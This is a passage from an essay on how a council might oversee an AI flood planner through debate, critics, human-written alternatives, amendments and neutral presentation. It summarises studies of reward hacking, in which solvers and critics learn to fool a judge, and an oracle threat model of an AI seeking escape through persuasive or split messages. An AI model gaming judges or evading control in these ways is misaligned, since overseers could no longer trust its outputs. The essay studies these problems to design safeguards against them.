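The halving game works only if the critic can tell which half is wrong. In human debates about physics questions that Beth Barnes described in 2020, dishonest debaters sometimes broke their case into so many difficult steps that their opponents couldn't find the bad one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both sides may know that there is a flaw somewhere, but the honest side can only guess at random where it is, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains.

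Suppose the planner argues that the wall is safe because each of 100 stretches of bank can bear its weight, and attaches a long soil analysis for each. One analysis is wrong, and the critic is sure of that but can't tell which. If the rules require the critic to name a stretch, it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right one, and otherwise the planner wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic a different job. The proposer, called the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability of each. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. The flood critic would give every stretch a 99 per cent chance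 of holding. A planner that doesn't know where the bad stretch is can't show that any of these figures is wrong, and together they imply that one stretch will probably fail.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. But the new rules make it harder for an honest prover to win. Suppose all 100 stretches are sound, but the planner cannot show that each is certain rather than 99 per cent likely to hold. If the stretches are independent, the estimated chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the planner loses even though it is right.

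An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. A planner could supply one by designing a second embankment behind the first, so that a few weak stretches wouldn't flood the town. If every workable argument for a plan is unstable, the procedure rejects the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid rewarding an AI for a false claim. But if the council rejects a sound plan, it keeps the old embankment, which may be unsafe.

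The theorem assumes idealised players and a human judge who answers the smallest questions correctly. The revised paper of July 2026 corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

### Debates in front of human judges

Early tests of whether people can pick out the honest side gave mixed results. In experiments with debates of one or two turns about short stories, judges did not become significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result with questions about the same stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges could not read the story but could question the debaters and decide when to stop, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that human and AI judges both became more accurate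 as the debaters became stronger. This was encouraging for the theory, since more persuasive debaters might have helped the liar just as much.

In these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't seen. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate without that advantage did not significantly improve on asking a weak AI judge for the answer directly. Debate is therefore more likely to help a council when its planners can quote from surveys that its members haven't read.

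Because people usually come to a decision with opinions, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied contested claims and sorted their human judges by whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views. Debates between two AI advisers helped the judges assess the claims more accurately than a single adviser did.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on obscure technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. In the main test, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

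The gain from debate is statistically significant but hard to interpret. If the debates had only confused people into guessing at random, their score would still have risen from 41.3 to 50 per cent. The remaining 7.6 points could be due to chance in a group of about 90 people.

Carro and colleagues got their best result by combining people's separate verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. This suggests council members should each write down a verdict before talking. AI judges were less dependable. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that fall could be due to chance.

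Debaters can also sway judges with rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They added tricks such as padding or needless jargon to one side's speeches, sometimes the right side's and sometimes the wrong side's. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Ordinary padding may have less effect, because the study kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the side with the tricks, and those who did were less likely to vote for it.

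Judges were also right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the truthful side may have spoken first in the two easier mysteries. A council can guard against both problems with little effort by giving critic and planner the same number of words and showing half its members the exchange in the opposite order. It could also ask members to note the evidence for each claim before they decide. Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others, though they may have been more careful readers.

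### When training rewards the critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied what critics learn from being rewarded. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems. The model sometimes wrote solutions and sometimes attacked them, and a weaker Gemini model acted as judge, voting eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to train the model.

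With no critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could still tell correct solutions from wrong ones after much longer training. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one, and 77.3 when Kenton and colleagues trained it directly on the correct answers.

This worked only because they restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to fool the judge by default unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which they discuss, the critic learned to exploit the judge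 with spurious objections. When Kenton and colleagues made their judge weaker still, the solver fooled it sooner, but letting the solver answer the critic made up for this.

The council can't check a flood plan against a known right answer, so it wouldn't notice if its critic had started to win arguments with empty objections. It could occasionally test the critic on old plans, including some with known faults and some that have served a town well for decades. If the critic attacks both kinds equally hard, its objections don't help the council tell good plans from bad ones.

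### A critic from another model family

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, so the council might choose a critic from a different developer. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether this makes errors more independent. They gave open models 300 real-world claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. Two proposing roles quoted passages for or against each claim. An auditor then read each quotation without knowing whether the proposer thought it supported or opposed the claim. Software worked out a verdict from the quotations the auditor accepted, or gave none if too little evidence remained.

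In one version of the procedure, a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba played every role. Pavlíček and colleagues looked at the claims this model got wrong when judging alone. The procedure gave a verdict on 52 of them and got 24 wrong. When a model from Google's Gemma family replaced Qwen as auditor, 32 of 59 verdicts were wrong. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the outside auditor shared fewer of Qwen's errors.

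The reason is that the Gemma model and the mid-sized Qwen model made very similar mistakes to begin with. As judges, their overlap was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap. The overlap between the mid-sized Qwen model and a smaller one from its own family was only 0.52. The mid-sized model was reluctant to give a verdict, while the small one was decisive, and using the small one to audit the larger one's proposals improved the larger one's results by 10 percentage points. Even so, the pair got 186 claims right, as many as the small model alone. A council should therefore choose auditors by testing them on its own kind of evidence, not by brand.

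The roles also did no better than simple repetition. The small model got 196 claims right when it read the evidence five times and took a majority vote. It got 195 right, with a similar amount of computation, when the procedure's verdict replaced the model's own wherever the procedure reached one. The procedure leaves a record of quotations for people to check, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The small model still rejected the claim, because a passage about something else mentioned a prank website called React 365. The auditor accepted the quotation, which was accurate. These were compressed open models with their reasoning switched off, so the leading models may do better.

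### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations used critics long before AI. In devil's advocacy, somebody attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, a second group reverses the plan's assumptions, builds a counterplan on them and debates it with the first group. A devil's advocate would criticise the price of the flood wall, while a dialectical group might reverse the assumption that the water has to stay in the river and propose letting it flood the upstream fields.

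In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with groups that aimed for consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out sound assumptions. However, the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, report that groups using either form of conflict did significantly better than the average of their members, while the consensus groups did not.

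Results are less consistent when devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are compared with an ordinary expert report. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the early results as conflicting. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found clearer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, still conclude from past research that both methods improve on expert advice that includes no conflict.

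It also matters whether the critic believes the objections. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that a sincere dissenter prompted better thinking in a group than somebody playing devil's advocate. In his 1972 case for multiple advocacy, Alexander George wanted American presidents to hear officials argue for the foreign policies they believed in, while a neutral manager kept the debate fair. For this to work, the advocates need roughly equal information, influence and skill, the president has to take part, and there has to be enough time to argue. By that standard, a river engineer with one free afternoon could not adequately challenge an AI planner that has read every soil survey in the county.

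An AI instructed to object is also playing a role, but it can still be useful. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The groups received advice from an AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. It was right 66 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time for Black defendants with few previous offences. A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 argued against either this advice or the group's majority view.

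Groups were better at knowing when to rely on the AI if the chatbot challenged its advice and joined the discussion. Challenging the majority had no significant effect. The improvement came mainly in cases like those in the AI's training data, not in the cases where its advice was worst. These groups performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a council that judged its critic by its members' satisfaction might well get rid of a good one.

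Later work looks at people who are afraid to disagree. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Counterarguments from an AI improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. In another version, juniors could also send the AI private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. These juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. In an earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior was glad of the AI's support: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the decision came out the same. These findings concern how people felt, so they don't show whether the groups made better decisions.

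### Missing options, ends and the fallback

A critic can find every fault in three plans and still leave the council with only those three to choose from. In the holiday debate, Bob instead beats Alaska by naming a better destination. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice can be sure of winning only if she starts with the best one. The council could likewise reward a critic for naming an option the council prefers to everything on the list, such as the upstream fields. The critic would still have to think of the fields, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' studies had fixed positions, so their results don't show how often an AI critic would think of such an option. An option added late also needs its own round of criticism, or it may win only because nobody has attacked it.

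Critics are most useful when checkable evidence can settle the dispute. A critic could show, for example, that the buyout would scatter 300 households across the county and close the local school. No document can settle whether keeping neighbours together matters more than keeping taxes low, because that is a question about the town's ends. A debate about it would still produce a winner, but the winner might only be the better speaker. The council can ask its critics to report facts, such as that 300 households would have to move, and let residents judge whether that is acceptable.

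Harsh criticism of every plan also favours the fallback. Suppose the fields are worth 0.7 to the town, the wall 0.55 and the old embankment 0.4. If skilled critics persuade the council to mark down both plans by 0.35, the fields still beat the wall, by 0.35 to 0.2, but the old embankment beats both. This can happen even when the critics treat the two plans equally, because they don't criticise the embankment.

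The council can avoid this by listing the old embankment as an option and giving it a critic with the same word limit as the rest. That critic would have to say how likely the embankment is to fail and what the next flood would cost. Somebody should also speak for the embankment, because voters who fear the fallback will approve a bigger budget, as Oregon's school districts found.

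## Requiring alternatives written by people

Suppose the council asks the county's river engineer to write a flood plan of her own, and she proposes a 12-million-dollar scheme that lets the upstream fields flood. In the setter model, where one unit is 20 million dollars and the council's ideal is 1, her plan lies at 0.6. It limits the planner just as a guaranteed repair at the same price would, because an AI plan must lie between 0.6 and 1.4 to beat it. The 39-million-dollar wall, at almost 2, could beat building nothing but loses to her plan. The most expensive wall the planner can now get approved costs just under 28 million.

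If the planner offers the cheaper wall, the council votes for it and does not adopt the engineer's plan, but her plan has still saved the town 11 million dollars. A council that judged human-written alternatives by how often it adopted them would miss this benefit.

In general, the winning plan can be no further from the ideal, in either direction, than the human plan is. An engineer who wanted to spend 28 million dollars would therefore restrain the planner as much as one who wanted to spend 12 million. The engineer's plan doesn't have to be excellent, but the council must be willing to adopt it if the planner offers something worse.

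The protection is weaker if the planner sees her plan first. When she has offered 0.6, for example, it can offer 1.39 and be sure of winning. If her plan is sealed and the planner treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a bigger wall is more likely to lose. A planner that wants the works to be as large as possible on average then does best by offering 1.33, or about 27 million dollars. Averaged over all the plans the engineer might have written, the council ends up 0.28 units from its ideal, compared with 0.5 if the planner always sees her plan first. With several AI planners, publishing the leading plan lets the others improve on it, but an engineer who has spent a month on one plan can't keep producing counteroffers.

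### The right to amend

People can also amend the planner's text instead of writing their own. In legislatures, an open rule lets members amend a proposal before the vote, and a closed rule forbids it. When the choice is a single number, an open rule ends the planner's advantage, because any councillor can replace 39 million with 20 million. The effect is less obvious when councillors want different things, as they would if the plan decided whose street got protection.

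*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) compared closed and open rules in a laboratory. Groups of five students divided 25 dollars by majority vote, and a die decided whose proposal came first. Under the closed rule, the group voted on it immediately. Under the open rule, a second member, also picked by a die, could either send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment to compete with it. The money shrank by a fifth after each round that ended without a final agreement.

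The experiment followed a 1989 model by David Baron and John Ferejohn. Under the closed rule, a proposer needs two votes besides her own. A member who rejects the proposal can expect about a fifth of the remaining 20 dollars, so 4 dollars should buy a vote, which leaves the proposer with 17. Under the open rule, a vote costs 6 dollars, because a member left out of a later proposal may get the chance to amend it. The proposer keeps 13.

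Real proposers took far less than this, but the open rule cut their share by about the same proportion. In the proposals that passed, they kept 8.30 dollars on average under the closed rule and 6.21 under the open rule. The members with the smallest shares gained most. In the last five of the fifteen votes, 65 per cent of closed-rule proposals gave two of the five members 2 dollars or less between them, compared with 4 per cent of open-rule proposals. Members whose share was below 4 dollars amended the proposal in all 35 cases, and nearly every amendment gave more to the two members with the smallest shares.

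Allowing amendments delayed agreement. Closed-rule groups agreed in the first round in 96 per cent of votes and open-rule groups in 75 per cent, and delays under the open rule used up at least 5 per cent of the money on average.

The even division under the open rule may depend on who makes the proposals. Britz and Gersbach later reworked the theory and found that it implies longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. The students instead reached agreement sooner and divided the money more equally than the original prediction. Frechette and colleagues attribute much of this to fairness, since people usually rejected shares well below an equal fifth, and to proposers' reluctance to ask for enough to justify the risk of an amendment. An AI planner might not be so reluctant, but it would still need the votes of people who care about fairness.

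Practice also matters. A second experiment used the closed rule for 25 votes, and one participant followed a program that pressed for larger shares. In the last three votes, proposers asked for an average of $12.05, compared with $9.22 at the end of the first experiment. A planner that has put proposals to hundreds of councils has had much more practice than these students.

Members can only amend what comes before them. Daniel Magleby, Nathan Monroe and Gregory Robinson found that amendments in the US House of Representatives moderated proposals but left the power to block intact. An AI planner blocks the upstream fields by leaving them off the list, and the council can then amend the height of the wall without anybody thinking of the fields. A councillor who does think of them and moves to replace the whole plan has written a human alternative.

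### How many good options people miss

The engineer could overlook the fields too. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Charles Gettys and his group at the University of Oklahoma asked students how to relieve the campus parking shortage. The typical student listed 11 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to consider seriously. Together, the students listed at least 25 ideas of that quality. Nearly two-thirds suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7 per cent suggested improving the local trolley and bus services, which raters judged the best idea.

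Gettys (1983) reports in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* that students who could earn up to a dollar for each good idea did about as well as students who earned nothing extra. The students typically guessed that they had missed about three good ideas, when they had missed more than twenty. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) published their evaluation of people's option lists in *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

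A few people came close to the combined list of everyone who took part, which shows that it wasn't an impossible standard for one person. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their department could go on attracting good graduate students. They averaged 26 different ideas each, about twice as many as undergraduates had produced for other problems. But the graduate students knew the subject well, and they had unlimited time and a week between sessions to think of more.

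Engelmann and Gettys gave the same graduate students a problem outside their expertise and compared them with undergraduates. The graduates still covered an average of 5 of the 6 broad kinds of solution, while the undergraduates covered 3.2. The graduates also scored about twice as high on an unusual-uses test. This suggests that talent for producing varied ideas matters at least as much as expertise, although graduate students differ from undergraduates in other ways. In related experiments, car mechanics and university course advisers listed possible explanations for a set of facts, and their lists were nearly as incomplete as those of people without their training.

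A council looking for someone to write an alternative shouldn't rely only on the engineer who knows most about rivers. It could pair the engineer with a resident who is good at inventing things, but the two should start by working separately. In another of the Oklahoma experiments, people saw which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. One person's list had a 34 per cent chance of including the correct major. The chance was 43 per cent for four people who discussed the problem, and 54 per cent for the combined lists of four people who worked alone. The council will probably get more ideas about a flood if it asks everyone for a written list before holding a public workshop.

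### Ends that people forget

People also leave out some of their own ends. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants listed their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. They left out nearly half of the objectives that they later identified as relevant to themselves, and considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. *Generating Objectives* reports the same result in a case study of a strategic decision at a high-tech firm.

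Recognizing an objective is easier than thinking of it, but some people may agree that an objective matters just because somebody suggested it. The high importance ratings are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out. The difference between recognizing an objective and adopting a suggested one matters if an AI makes the suggestions. An AI planner that reminds residents that they want to keep their school open helps them state an end they already have, but if it suggests that they have always wanted a riverside promenade, it may give them a new end that a wall would serve.

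There are ways to help people remember their objectives without supplying the answers. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) conclude that people omit objectives because they don't consider a wide enough range of concerns and don't think deeply enough about the concerns they do consider. In three experiments, people produced more objectives of no lower quality when the task was organized under category names, or when they were warned that they had missed important objectives and challenged to do better. Other measures, including sample objectives, helped less.

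The council could therefore give residents a sheet of headings, such as safety, money, land and neighbours, and once they have filled it in, return it with a note that something important is missing. The headings shape the answers to some extent, so people should choose them. The completed sheet can then help people draft the plans. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that people think of fewer than half of their worthwhile alternatives, and that prompting them with their objectives improves the number and quality of the alternatives they produce. An engineer who reads "keep neighbours together" just before drafting is less likely to begin with a buyout.

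### What a machine's list can add

If people miss so much, the obvious remedy is to have an AI write the list. The Oklahoma group tried an early version of this with the task about courses and majors. It asked many people which majors each course suggested and stored the pooled answers in a computer. Other participants wrote their own lists, then looked at the computer's suggestions and added any they liked. The chance that a list contained the right answer rose from 48 to 57 per cent for students and from 51 to 60 per cent for professional course advisers. A list of every reasonably likely major would have had a 91 per cent chance.

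Answers that appeared on the participants' lists but not on the computer's accounted for less than one percentage point. Gettys concludes that the computer's list alone would have done as well as a person and the computer together.

A language model may have a similar advantage over the river engineer, since it was trained on much of what other engineers have published about floods. Her contribution might be hard to justify if the council only wanted as many sensible ideas as possible. But the Oklahoma computer followed a fixed rule about what to display and had no stake in which answer people chose, whereas a planner biased towards walls could leave out the upstream fields despite having information about them. The engineer may also know things nobody has written down, such as that the farmer upstream is about to retire and would be glad to be paid for wet fields. University courses and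 majors leave little room for that kind of knowledge.

Her plan also limits what the planner can get the council to accept. A plan copied from an old engineering manual can do that just as well as an original one.

### Who should write first

If the council wants both lists, it has to decide whether people should start theirs before or after seeing the AI's. Seeing the AI's list first risks fixation, where people's ideas stay close to an example they have been shown. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith showed designers an example before asking for their own designs. The designers tended to copy its features, even some that the instructions had ruled out.

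The Oklahoma group found something similar with parking. When students said they had no more ideas, the researchers gave some of them general hints, such as to find more parking without building anything, and gave others specific examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together. Students given hints came up with an average of 3.4 further ideas and 1.7 new kinds of solution, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 for those given examples. Most of the ideas that followed the examples were small variations on them. An AI's list of three flood plans consists of specific examples, so people who see two walls on it may well suggest another wall.

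In another experiment, students worked in pairs. Each saw their partner's ideas arrive on a screen but believed that they came from an experimental AI program. These pairs produced 41 per cent more ideas than pairs who worked separately, but about two-thirds of the extra ideas were minor elaborations of the "program's" suggestions. Their overall score, which took quality into account, was about 7 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

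Peinuan Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, ran a more direct test with real language models, asking 60 people to come up with ideas for a piece of writing. Those who used a model from the start had fewer original ideas and felt less confident in their own creativity than those who first thought alone and used it afterwards. The result may not carry over fully to flood planning, which involves budgets and hydrology that a writing task does not. These experiments also measured people's ideas, not the decisions they would have made with them.

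Together, these findings favour having people draft plans before they see the AI's list. Residents would state their ends, the engineer and a few others would each draft plans on their own, and the council would seal the drafts before opening the AI's list. The drafters could then revise their plans or add to them, which would preserve the gain that the Oklahoma participants got from the computer. If they get stuck early on, they can ask an AI for general strategies, such as letting the water go somewhere harmless, instead of finished plans. Simply giving them more time is a poor substitute, because when the Oklahoma students returned to the parking problem after a week, most of their new ideas were variations on their old ones.

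This order takes longer. A council with a condemned embankment may not be able to wait a month for the engineer's draft, but residents can list their ends in an evening. Without that list, the council might adopt the ends stated in the introduction to the AI's plan.

### An AI that can only choose from a human list

People can also write the options and have the AI pick one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape human control, and some message would persuade people to release it. An oracle that could write freely would send that message, but a "low-bandwidth" oracle can't, because it can only choose from a list of answers that people have already checked.

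In the flooded town, the engineer and residents would write ten plans and the AI would name one. Its answer would carry at most about 3.3 bits of information, and people would already have settled details such as the route of the wall. At worst, the AI would recommend the worst plan on the list, and the council could still reject it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke require, among other conditions, that the oracle's reward depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A council that asked it for a route this year, a height next year and a contractor the year after might end up with a combination that nobody had checked.

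Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The questions should therefore break down into parts that people can verify separately.

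The oracle must also be unable to make an answer come true by giving it. If it names a company whose share price will rise, investors may buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. Asking which flood plan will work best doesn't quite meet this standard, because a council might give the AI's choice its best engineers and largest budget, and the plan would then succeed partly because the AI had named it.

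Finally, somebody has to grade the answer. This is easy with a list of companies, because the market shows how all of them performed. The reward can run from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. With flood plans, the council sees only how the plan it builds turns out. For a similar problem with research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the AI's choice and a randomly picked project, and rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does. The town could try the AI's choice on one short stretch of river and a random plan on another. Armstrong and O'Rourke would also allow people to grade the results subjectively, but this could teach a model to please its judges, as training on people's choices can.

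Under this design, the AI can't point out what people have missed, such as the fields if the engineer and residents overlook them. The Oklahoma results suggest that people overlook a great deal. The design suits decisions where people already have a good list and a bad option could do great harm. In the flooded town, the problem is a missing option, so the council would probably do better with separate human and AI lists.

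### When the human option constrains nothing

The engineer's plan limits the planner only to the extent that the council would be willing to adopt it. Suppose she had two weeks to write it, and the council considers its rough costings as bad as missing the ideal by another 0.3 units. Her plan now counts as 0.7 units from the ideal, so the planner can get a wall of up to 1.7 units, or 34 million dollars. If the defects are as bad as missing by another 0.6 units, her plan is no better than building nothing, and the planner can again get a wall of up to 2 units.

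A polished presentation can make a plan seem better than it is. If the AI presents its wall with maps and animations and the engineer submits six typed pages, the council may underrate her plan. The council can put both plans into the same format and have someone independent estimate their costs. The AI shouldn't do this, because it could defeat the engineer's plan by overstating its cost.

Requiring a human-written alternative on every list also invites token ones. A town clerk who already favours the AI's wall could satisfy the rule with a plan to pile sandbags along the bank every winter. Such a plan does harm if it makes the wall look sensible, as the hopeless candidates do in Barberà and Coelho's lists of names. The author should therefore be someone who wants the plan to win. The council can also vote on the human plan against the fallback before it opens the AI's list. If the plan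 loses that vote, it doesn't restrain the planner, and the council should ask for another.

The engineer might also ask an AI model to write her plan. If she uses the same model as the planner, or one that makes the same mistakes, the council gets another AI option under a person's name. Banning AI use would be hard to enforce and would widen the gap in quality between her plan and the planner's. As a workable compromise, she could settle the main idea and write it down by hand, then use a different developer's model for the drawings and calculations. The council could keep her handwritten page as evidence of where the idea came from.

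The people who write the alternatives may lose their skill over the years. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent after the AI arrived. Other things may have changed at the clinics at the same time, but the result is consistent with lack of practice. An engineer whose plans are never built doesn't learn which of them would have worked. A town could build her plans for some of its smaller projects, where a second-best choice does little harm, so that she stays good enough to restrain the AI planner on the large ones.

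If AI planners become so much better than people that no human plan can compete, the right to amend the AI's plan may be more useful than an alternative written by people. A councillor who cuts the AI's 39-million-dollar wall to 20 million keeps most of its engineering and changes only the part that the town disagrees with. But an AI planner could write plans that stop working after small changes, such as a wall whose foundations make sense only at full height. The council could guard against this by asking for each plan at several sizes.

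## Withholding rankings, recommendations and defaults

Suppose the council now has four plans: the AI planner's plain wall, its wall with pumps, its buyout, and the river engineer's scheme to flood the upstream fields. The planner's summary page lists the plain wall first, labels it "recommended" and ranks every plan. It also includes a note that the town clerk will sign the contract for the plain wall on 1 March unless the council objects. The order, the label, the ranks and the default all favour the plain wall. The council can remove each of them separately, but it then needs something to replace what it removed.

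| What the council removes | What it gives up | What it can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| The preselected plan | A result if nobody acts | A vote by a set date, in which each member has to name a plan |
| The recommendation | The planner's opinion about which plan is best | Evidence for and against each plan |
| The ranking | The planner's opinion about how all the plans compare | Separate scores for safety, cost and so on, with no total |
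| The meaningful order | A hint about what to read first | A random order |

If the planner is honest and knows more about rivers than the council does, hiding its recommendation deprives the council of useful information. The case for withholding rankings, recommendations and defaults therefore depends on how people decide with and without them.

### A vote instead of a default

The best evidence on removing a default comes from retirement saving. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial firm that, until November 1997, gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join its savings plan. The firm then switched to telephone enrolment, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called. Three months after starting work, 69 per cent of those who had to return the form had joined,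 compared with 41 per cent of those who had to call to join. The gap was still 17 percentage points after two years.

The employees who had to choose early don't seem to have chosen carelessly. On average, they immediately picked savings rates similar to those the later group took up to 30 months to reach, and their choices were no more erratic. The comparison isn't a true experiment, and Carroll and colleagues can't separate the effect of forcing a choice from that of replacing paper with a telephone. The firm also improved the savings plan when it made the switch, but this should have encouraged the later group to join, so the comparison may understate the effect.

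Forcing a choice did more than a reminder would have. At another company, Carroll and colleagues looked at 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the savings plan and had received a survey about their retirement saving. Of the 123 who answered it, and so had certainly thought about the subject, 3.3 per cent joined the plan within four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who didn't answer.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a forced choice works best when people want different things and tend to put decisions off. A default is better when one option suits nearly everybody and few people can judge the options, as with investment funds. People may also treat a default as advice. When one company began enrolling some employees automatically, other employees moved savings towards the default fund.

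The flood decision meets the conditions for a forced choice, because residents want different things and councils often postpone difficult votes. The council should therefore cancel the clerk's instruction and set a date for its own vote. If every plan loses, the old embankment stays as the fallback. The savings firm also had a fallback, since employees who ignored the form stayed out of the plan, but it didn't publicize this, and only 5 per cent failed to return the form. A council should state its fallback openly, because Oregon's voters approved larger school budgets when they misjudged what would happen if they voted no.

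### Shuffling the order

California has drawn lots for the order of names on its ballots since 1975. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and the result sets the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the top name moves to the bottom. Ho and Imai (2008) used this lottery in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* to study 473 candidates for statewide office between 1978 and 2002.

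In general elections, being listed first made no detectable difference to major-party candidates. In primaries, where everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party, it gained them about two percentage points and might have changed the winner in as many as 12 per cent of the races. In nonpartisan races, the gain was two to three points. Order seems to matter most when voters have little else to go on. *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018) cites a study of Texas primaries by Darren Grant in which moving from last to first gained candidates nearly ten points in judicial and other little-known contests. Councillors choosing between flood plans have no party labels to guide them, but after debating four plans for a month they know far more about them than most voters know about a candidate for judge, so the order may influence them less.

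A random order stops the planner from choosing which plan comes first, but whichever plan the lottery puts there still has an advantage. In California's local elections, the lottery sets a single order for each race. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, analysed more than 29,000 of these elections and found that coming first raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points and a white man's by just under two and a half. They explain the difference by the attention the top position draws, which most helps candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook. If the same is true of plans, the unfamiliar scheme to flood the fields would gain more from the top position than the wall would.

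The council can spread the advantage by listing the plans in different orders for different members. With eight members and four plans, each plan can come first for two of them. The council should draw the orders only after the plans are final. Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz (2020), in *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position*, found that Colombian campaigns changed their behaviour after a lottery gave them the top place. If the voting form requires members to rank all four plans, some may fill in the boxes in a pattern. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* warns that such patterns can affect results even when the order is completely random.

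The travel site Expedia ran an experiment in which some customers saw hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, found that these customers clicked more often on hotels near the top, even though position was unrelated to quality. Once they had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it.

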